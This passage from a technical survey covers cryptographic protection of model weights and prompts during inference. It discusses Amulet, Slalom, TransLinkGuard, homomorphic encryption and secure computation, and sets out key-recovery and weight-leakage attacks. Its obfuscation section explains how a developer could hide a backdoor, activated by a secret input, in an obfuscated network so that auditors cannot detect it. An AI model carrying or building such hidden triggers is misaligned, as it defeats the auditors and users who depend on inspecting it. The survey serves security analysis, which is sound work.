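The proof's treatment of the input is a more serious problem. It sets X to zero "without loss of generality", but zero is the only input for which the product the GPU computes, PXW₁Q₁, is zero for all weights. Suppose W₁ is a column with entries 5 and 2. The input (2, −5) gives 2·5 − 5·2 = 0, so the product is zero whatever the masks are. Weights in a different ratio would give a non-zero result. If the layer has several outputs, an attacker doesn't have to search for such inputs. For a one-row input x, a fresh P only rescales the result, while Q₁ stays fixed, so the attacker can compare the directions of xW₁Q₁ for different x and work out which combinations of the rows of W₁ add up to zero.

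### One layer at a time

The theorems cover each layer separately, and *Amulet* argues that running the layers in sequence leaks nothing more. That conclusion does not follow when layers share masks. For example, a one-time pad's ciphertext and key each reveal nothing about the message, but together they reveal all of it. The same objection applies to the paper's argument that many queries leak no information because a single query leaks none.

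The attention layers show the problem. For one head, *Amulet* releases the query and key weights as N⁻¹W_qGᵀ and N⁻¹W_kG⁻¹, where N and G are secret matrices. The masks have to be related in this way so that they cancel in the attention scores. The GPU therefore sees the true scores, with only the order of the tokens shuffled. For a one-token input x, there is nothing to shuffle, and before scaling the score is

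xW_qW_kᵀxᵀ.

If x = 1, W_q = 2 and W_k = 3, the attention score exposed to the GPU is 6 under every key. A user who can feed chosen vectors into an attention layer of width 768 needs about 295,000 of these scores to solve for the symmetric part of W_qW_kᵀ, and longer inputs provide many scores at once.

The value and output weights leak information without any query. *Amulet* releases them as N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN, and multiplying the two gives N⁻¹W_vW_oN. This product has the same eigenvalues as W_vW_o, so a customer could compare them with the eigenvalues of public models.

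The theorem about non-linear functions has similar gaps. The scaling factors for ReLU are positive, so the GPU can calculate the share of negative inputs. GELU, a smoother function that GPT-2 uses instead, doesn't commute with scaling, so each block has to contain one unscaled copy. The matrices that restore the masks have non-zero entries only where they pick out these copies, so the GPU can locate the copies and read GELU's true inputs in shuffled order. The attack on shuffled hidden states showed that sorting such values removes much of the protection.

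These leaks contradict the claim of zero information, and a customer with a public base model could compare them with that model. They don't reveal a whole model, though, and nobody appears to have tried to steal a whole model protected by Amulet. Mixing the columns should also defeat ArrowMatch, which needs each released column to come from a single private one.

Fresh keys limit how long a stolen key is useful and stop an attacker from averaging over many sessions, but they don't help against an attack that works without the key. Yi and colleagues note that even perfectly random sampling preserves the invariants of the sampled operation. A new A in GELO only produces another matrix with the same row space, and a new N in Amulet would leave the eigenvalues of W_vW_o unchanged. By contrast, adding a fresh, uniformly random mask in a finite number system makes every output equally likely for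 any input. Amulet's T is meant to be such a mask, but the GPU removes it after the first layer, leaving the multiplicative masks to protect the later layers.

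## Blinding and encryption that hold for every input

Unlike Amulet's designers, Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, put a fresh additive mask on the input of every linear layer, and only the TEE can remove it. They designed the scheme for a cloud provider that knows the model but must not see the client's data. The provider's server contains a TEE next to a fast, untrusted GPU. A layer with weights W and input x takes four steps:

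1. Before x arrives, the TEE draws a random vector r, the mask, and computes rW.
2. The TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + rW.
4. The TEE subtracts rW, applies the non-linear function itself and masks the result afresh for the next layer.

All arithmetic is modulo a prime p. Tramèr and Boneh multiply inputs and weights by 2⁸, round them to integers and use p = 2²⁴ − 3, which exceeds every value in their networks, so no result wraps around. Rounding lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

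For any number x and any value c from 0 to p − 1, exactly one mask turns x into c, namely r = c − x. The TEE draws that mask with probability 1/p, so the GPU receives c with probability 1/p whatever x is. For a vector of m numbers, each possible view has probability 1/pᵐ, whatever the vector is. This proves guarantee (2) of the first section with ε = 0. If every layer of every query has its own truly random mask, guarantee (3) also holds, because an attacker can learn nothing about later masks from earlier views.

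For example, let p = 11, x = (1, 2) and W be a column with entries 2 and 3, so that xW = 8. The TEE chooses the mask r = (9, 6) and computes rW = 36 = 3 modulo 11 in advance. The GPU receives x + r = (10, 8) and returns 10·2 + 8·3 = 44 = 0 modulo 11. The TEE subtracts rW to recover xW = 0 − 3 = 8 modulo 11. The input (4, 5) with the mask (6, 3) would also produce (10, 8), so the GPU cannot determine which of the two inputs the client sent.

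If the TEE uses (9, 6) again for the input (4, 2), the GPU receives (2, 8) and can subtract the earlier (10, 8) to get (3, 0). This reveals that the first number rose by 3 and the second stayed the same. If the GPU also has either input, it can compute the other.

### The cost of fresh masks

Computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing xW. The TEE therefore saves time only if it prepares rW while idle. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues point out in *Slalom at the Carnival* that preparation and query together take longer than running the whole network inside the TEE, and that a busy server can run out of masks. They also found that Slalom's published code prepares rW outside the TEE, which a comment in the code describes as insecure.

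Slalom's reported speed excludes the time spent on this preparation. Slalom processed images 4 to 11 times as fast as the TEE alone, and an unprotected GPU processed them over 50 times as fast as the TEE. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) reports that Slalom was about ten times slower than an unprotected GPU. Masking and unmasking take much of the time because VGG-16, a standard image classifier, produces 47 MB of intermediate values for a single image.

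Language models are harder to mask because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the prompt, so the TEE cannot prepare a product with a fixed W in advance. *SpliTEE* (2026) adapts masking to language models, but combines it with differential privacy instead of relying on perfect masks.

### Masks from a fixed stock

One shortcut is to prepare K vectors n₁, …, n_K and compute their products with W once, then build each mask as a linear combination of the vectors with fresh random coefficients. Saini, Jiang and Liu tested this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. For one layer of Llama 3 8B with K = 10, the stored vectors and products take up about 0.7 MB, compared with 224 MB for the weights.

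All the masks then lie in a space of K dimensions. With K = 1 and n₁ = (1, 3), for instance, every mask is a multiple of (1, 3). The second number in each mask is three times the first, so the mask cancels out of 3x₁ − x₂, and the GPU can compute that value for every input.

Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard, which uses masks to keep the GPU from learning its secret permutations. The GPU supplies the vector that the TEE masks, so an attacker can choose it:

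1. The attacker submits zero vectors and gets back pure noise. Slightly more than K of these reveal the whole noise space.
2. The attacker builds a filter that removes everything in that space.
3. The attacker submits vectors with a single 1 in each possible position and sees through the filter where the permutation moves it.

The attack failed with fewer than K noise samples and always succeeded with K. Building each mask from a random subset of the stock only made the attacker collect more samples. Attacking one layer of Llama 3 8B took 14,346 queries and about six minutes, and attacking one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took 101 minutes.

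Soter and TSQP use a similar stock to check the GPU's work. The TEE mixes test vectors with known answers into the real data. An attacker who finds the space the test vectors lie in can answer them correctly and falsify the results for the real data.

Masking properly requires computing fresh masks inside the TEE, which is slow. With a 128-token prompt, this delayed the first token of Llama 3 8B's reply by 187 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the stock.

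Bruhns and colleagues propose a compromise called Carnival. The GPU draws 453 public random vectors and multiplies them by W. For each mask, the TEE picks a secret random subset and adds up its vectors and their products, which takes no multiplications. Recovering the subset from its sum is a subset sum problem, and the best attack they know would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. They estimate that this makes preparation 2.2 to 11 times faster.

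The masks cannot be pseudorandom for long inputs, although the protocol's proof treats them as if they were. For an input x of 4,096 numbers, there are 3,643 independent vectors perpendicular to all 453 public vectors. Taking the dot product of the masked input x + r with any of them removes the mask r and leaves an exact linear equation in x. If x is one of 150,000 rows in a public embedding table, a single equation modulo 2²⁴ − 3 would usually identify it. This objection comes from independent analysis of the published protocol and appears to be untested.

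### Proving that a view reveals nothing

A simulation proof is a common way to show that a view reveals nothing about the secret input. The prover writes a program, the simulator, that produces a fake view without the secret input, then shows that no attacker can tell the fake from a real one. For Slalom's masks, the simulator outputs random numbers modulo p. Attackers could run the simulator themselves and compute from the fake view whatever they can compute from a real one, so the proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

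The simulator may use anything the protocol reveals on purpose, such as the length of the prompt. A simulator for ConjFormer would also need the lengths of the embeddings and the distances between them, which together nearly determine the prompt.

In practice, Slalom's TEE generates its masks from a short key with AES, so they are not truly random. A hybrid argument covers this case by moving from a real run on input x to one on x′ in three steps. The first step replaces the AES output with truly random masks, which an attacker can detect with an advantage of at most δ, since a larger advantage would break AES. The second replaces x with x′, which the attacker cannot detect. The third returns to AES, which adds at most another δ. The attacker can therefore distinguish x from x′ with an advantage of at most 2δ.

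Hybrid arguments also extend a guarantee from one query to many by changing one query at a time from x to x′ and adding up the adversary's advantages. If each change adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total for a million queries is at most about 2⁻⁸⁰.

Each step of the proof changes one message and has to hold while the attacker can see all the others. The prover must therefore be able to produce the other messages without the secret that protects the changed one. This is easy with fresh masks but impossible with a reused mask, even though each message by itself is perfectly hidden. *Amulet* omits this condition from its argument about many queries.

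### From one input to all inputs

Suppose a scheme exposes each input only under a few bad keys. By the union bound, the probability that a key exposes at least one input is at most the sum of the probabilities that it exposes each one. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives 150,000¹⁶ ≈ 2²⁷⁵ prompts of 16 tokens. If the probability of exposure is at most 2⁻³¹⁵ for each prompt, the probability that the key exposes at least one of them is at most about 2²⁷⁵ · 2⁻³¹⁵ = 2⁻⁴⁰.

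A client who fixes the prompt before drawing the key doesn't need a guarantee that covers all prompts at once, since a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ for that prompt would give the same protection. The stronger guarantee matters when the adversary can choose the prompt after learning something about the key, for example from earlier views, because the adversary may then find a prompt that the key fails to protect.

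If any value of a random k-bit key exposes a given prompt, that prompt is exposed with a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. A failure probability of 2⁻³¹⁵ therefore requires a key of at least 315 bits, unless the scheme never fails. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the key would need more than 17,000 bits. Additive masks never fail, so Slalom's privacy doesn't depend on this calculation. Ordinary encryption with a 128-bit key also avoids the requirement, because guarantee (3) allows bad inputs to exist as long as nobody with limited computing power can find them.

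Tramèr and Boneh check the GPU's computation of y = xW with a secret random vector s. The TEE stores s and the product Ws, and tests whether the returned y satisfies ys = x(Ws). With two tests per layer, a wrong answer passes with probability about 2⁻⁴⁰. By a union bound, the probability that a wrong answer passes anywhere in a 50-layer network is at most about 50 · 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in 22 billion.

### Encryption from learning with errors

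Much of modern homomorphic encryption rests on Learning with Errors, the problem that Wang and colleagues tried to connect to ArrowCloak. To encrypt one bit, a client with a secret vector s draws a random vector a and a small error e, and sends a together with

b = a·s + e + (q/2)·bit, modulo q.

The client decrypts by computing b − a·s modulo q, which is close to 0 if the encrypted bit is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1. For example, let q = 17, s = (3, 5), a = (4, 7) and e = 1. Then a·s = 47 ≡ 13 (mod 17), and the encryption of a 1 has b = 13 + 1 + 8 = 22 ≡ 5 (mod 17). To decrypt, the client computes 5 − 13 = −8 ≡ 9 (mod 17), which is closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the bit is 1.

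The assumption is that nobody can efficiently distinguish pairs (a, a·s + e) from uniformly random ones. If a·s + e looks uniform, it still looks uniform after the client adds any message, by the same reasoning as for x + r. The client can reuse s for many messages because a and e are new each time.

The hardness assumption is average-case, but the average is over a, s and e, which the client draws from exactly the distribution in the assumption. The attacker chooses only the message, and the proof covers every message. In ArrowCloak, by contrast, the counterparts of a and e depended on the private weights.

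There is also a link between random instances and the hardest ones. Suppose an algorithm finds only 1% of all secrets. Given pairs (a, b) for any secret s, an attacker can draw a random t and add a·t to each b. Since

b + a·t = a·(s + t) + e,

the new pairs have the secret s + t, which is uniformly random. The algorithm succeeds with a probability of 1%, and the attacker can try again with another t. No secret is therefore much harder to find than a typical one.

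A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In 2005, Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances of Learning with Errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. "Worst case" here refers to the hardest lattice, not the hardest plaintext. The theorem is good evidence that random instances have no hidden weakness, but it doesn't prove that the lattice problems are hard. Practical systems use a faster variant of Learning with Errors with more algebraic structure, and their designers choose key sizes based on how much computation the best known attacks need.

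### Computing on ciphertexts and shares

Adding two of these ciphertexts adds their messages and their errors. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports multiplication, but the errors grow with every operation and eventually corrupt the result. As Mann and colleagues explain, a server can reset the errors by running the decryption procedure on encrypted data, a compute-intensive step called bootstrapping. The CKKS scheme, which most encrypted language models use, works with approximate real numbers and treats the error as a rounding error.

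Secure multi-party computation can instead split each number into shares, as Centaur does. Adding shared numbers requires no communication. To multiply shared numbers x and y, two parties use a prepared triple: shares of random a and b and of their product c = ab. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, then compute shares of

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

The numbers a and b are one-time masks for x and y, so this method also works for attention, where both factors are private. Mann and colleagues warn that each triple can be used for only one multiplication. Reusing a would reveal the difference between two values of x, as in the example modulo 11. The guarantee also requires that the parties not pool their shares.

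These methods are still slow, but the times are falling. The first section's figure of eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B is for BumbleBee, a two-party protocol. PUMA takes five minutes for the same model, according to the title of its paper, which *FESC* (2026) cites. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption on a GPU to generate each token from Llama 3 8B in less than 100 seconds. An unprotected copy generated 240 tokens per second in tests by Saini and colleagues, so generation under encryption is up to about 24,000 times slower, although the hardware may differ.

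Themis, an open-source system for running Llama 3 8B under homomorphic encryption, processed a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100 GPU (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An adapted version of THOR, an earlier system, took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. The Themis server stores the weights unencrypted but handles the prompt, and everything computed from it, only in encrypted form. Themis does not hide the prompt's length from the server.

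The encryption guarantees privacy for every prompt, but correctness depends on the prompt being typical. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server replaces functions such as the exponential with polynomials that are accurate only within a certain range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ well near zero, but at x = −10 it gives 41 instead of 0.00005. Fan and colleagues set the ranges using ordinary text and add safety margins and range checks. They acknowledge that the calibration does not guarantee every input stays in range.

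### Hiding both the matrix and the vector

Slalom and the system of Fan and colleagues leave the weights visible to the server. Protocols for encrypted matrix-vector products hide both the matrix M and the vectors q that the client wants to multiply by it. A 2025 protocol by Benhamouda and others uses a pair of secret dual codes. A code here is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, and its dual is the set of all vectors perpendicular to every vector in the code.

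A simplified version without noise shows why this helps. Let the rows of a secret matrix G generate the code. The client stores MG on the server. To get Mq, it sends a vector q′ with Gq′ = q, and the server computes MGq′ = Mq. Adding any vector z from the dual code to q′ changes the query but not the answer, because Gz = 0.

Modulo 11, let M = 4, G = (1, 3) and q = 5. The server stores (4, 1). The vector (2, 1) is a valid query for q because 2 + 3·1 = 5, and (8, 1) is in the dual code because 8 + 3 = 11 = 0. The client can therefore send (2, 1) + (8, 1) = (10, 2). The server computes 4·10 + 1·2 = 42 = 9, which equals 4·5 modulo 11.

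If the client repeated a query, the differences between its disguised versions would expose the dual code, much as zero vectors exposed the stock of masks. The real protocol therefore adds noise. *Fast Bounded-Independence Functions and Their Duals* (2026) explains that, with noise, the protocol allows any number of queries, assuming that a secret subspace is hard to find from noisy samples. The paper also presents codes that encode the matrix and the queries in asymptotically optimal time. *Linear time encodable binary code achieving GV bound* (2025) offers other fast-encoding codes for the same purpose.

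Trapdoored matrices reduce the computation that masks require. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) defines them as matrices that look random but that someone with a secret key can multiply by a vector in far fewer than n² steps. A TEE could mask a company's weights by adding such a matrix R, then compute XR and subtract it, which would take too much computation with an ordinary random matrix.

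Trapdoored matrices could also supply Slalom with masks. *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2025) describes how to multiply a trapdoored matrix R by a known matrix and store the results. The n rows of R would serve as masks, and if multiplying a vector by R takes close to n steps, preparing all of them takes little more work than preparing one ordinary mask. The security of the newest and fastest constructions is still a conjecture, and it is not yet as well established as that of Learning with Errors.

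### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Ideally, a company that ships a model would give customers a program they can run but not reverse-engineer. Indistinguishability obfuscation is the best-studied version of this idea. An obfuscator O rewrites a program without changing what it computes. It is secure if, for every pair of programs C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell O(C₀) from O(C₁) noticeably better than by guessing. The attacker's success probability is taken only over the obfuscator's random choices, so this is a worst-case guarantee over pairs of programs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that an obfuscator for Boolean circuits would also give one for neural networks.

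Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, so the obfuscator has to hide the order. It also has to hide positive scaling around a ReLU, for the same reason. But the definition doesn't require it to hide anything that the function reveals. For example, if a program multiplies its input by a secret number, anyone can learn the number by entering 1.

Apart from a possible increase in size, such an obfuscator O is at least as good as any other. Suppose another method B hides a secret in a program C. If C is padded to the size of B(C), then O(C) is indistinguishable from O(B(C)), because C and B(C) compute the same function. Anyone who has B(C) can compute O(B(C)), so O(C) reveals no more than B(C) does.

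The same property could protect a dishonest developer. Suppose a developer adds a branch to a network that changes the answer whenever a pseudorandom generator, applied to part of the input, outputs a certain target string:

1. If the target is a truly random string much longer than the generator's input, almost certainly no input produces it. The branch never runs, and obfuscation hides that it exists.
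2. The developer now replaces the target with the generator's output on a secret string. Nobody can tell this target from a random one, but an input containing the secret string activates the branch.

By a hybrid argument, the obfuscated network with a working backdoor is indistinguishable from an honest obfuscated one, even to an auditor with all its code. Known obfuscators are far too slow for practical neural networks, so the risk is theoretical for now.

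### What the proofs leave out

Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server can learn a lot if it sees how the client reacts to its answers. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) recovered complete CKKS keys by observing only whether the client accepted each result.

Let the secret key be s, so that the client decrypts (a, b) as b − as. The server guesses a key u, picks a large t and returns (a + t, b + ut). The client gets

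(b + ut) − (a + t)s = b − as + t(u − s).

If u = s, the result is normal. Otherwise the last term makes it far too large, and a client that checks the range of its results rejects it or asks again. Guessing the whole key this way would take far too many guesses, since each of its N entries can be −1, 0 or 1. Bian and colleagues therefore use public keys that clients commonly provide for encrypted computation to build ciphertexts whose validity depends on a single entry. They need N queries to find the non-zero entries and one more query for each of those entries to find its sign.

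For N = 4,096, the attack took about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds. For N = 65,536, the size that Fan and colleagues use, it took about 109,000 queries and two to nineteen hours, depending on the other settings. The underlying encryption remained secure. Slalom's TEE can safely stop when a check fails, because whoever controls the GPU already knows whether it returned the right product.

A server may be able to provoke a reaction without malformed ciphertexts. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) notes that optimised systems usually leave so little room for error that unusually large inputs are likely to cause an overflow.

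Sharing decrypted results is also risky with CKKS. A decrypted result includes the error, so a server that sees it knows b − as exactly and can try to solve for s. The usual remedy is to add more noise before sharing the result. *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE* considers scaling that noise to the average-case error rather than the worst-case error. This requires less noise, but its security depends on who chooses the computation. Adding 10,000 independent ciphertexts produces an error about 100 times that of a single ciphertext, while adding 10,000 copies of one ciphertext multiplies its error by 10,000. Noise scaled to the first error would be 100 times too small for the second.

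Exact homomorphic schemes can leak information through rare decryption failures. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues describe a key recovery attack that extends to several of these schemes. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) note that designers can prevent the existing attacks by making the probability of such failures negligible.

These guarantees also don't cover the outputs of a computation. Mann and colleagues note that even if the protocol leaks nothing, a client with enough answers can copy a model or test whether a particular record was in its training data. The client learns more in hybrid systems, where it decrypts the output of every linear layer and computes the non-linear functions itself. Kim and Lee attacked such a system running ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and recovered their summary of every linear layer without errors, using 5,712 queries.

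Side channels are physical or timing signals, such as the memory addresses that a TEE accesses. Tramèr and Boneh exclude them from their proof but consider them a minor concern because a standard image network performs the same operations on every input. In a language model, however, splitting text into tokens and looking up their embeddings can access different addresses for different words, so a server that observes those addresses may learn the prompt without attacking the masks or the encryption.
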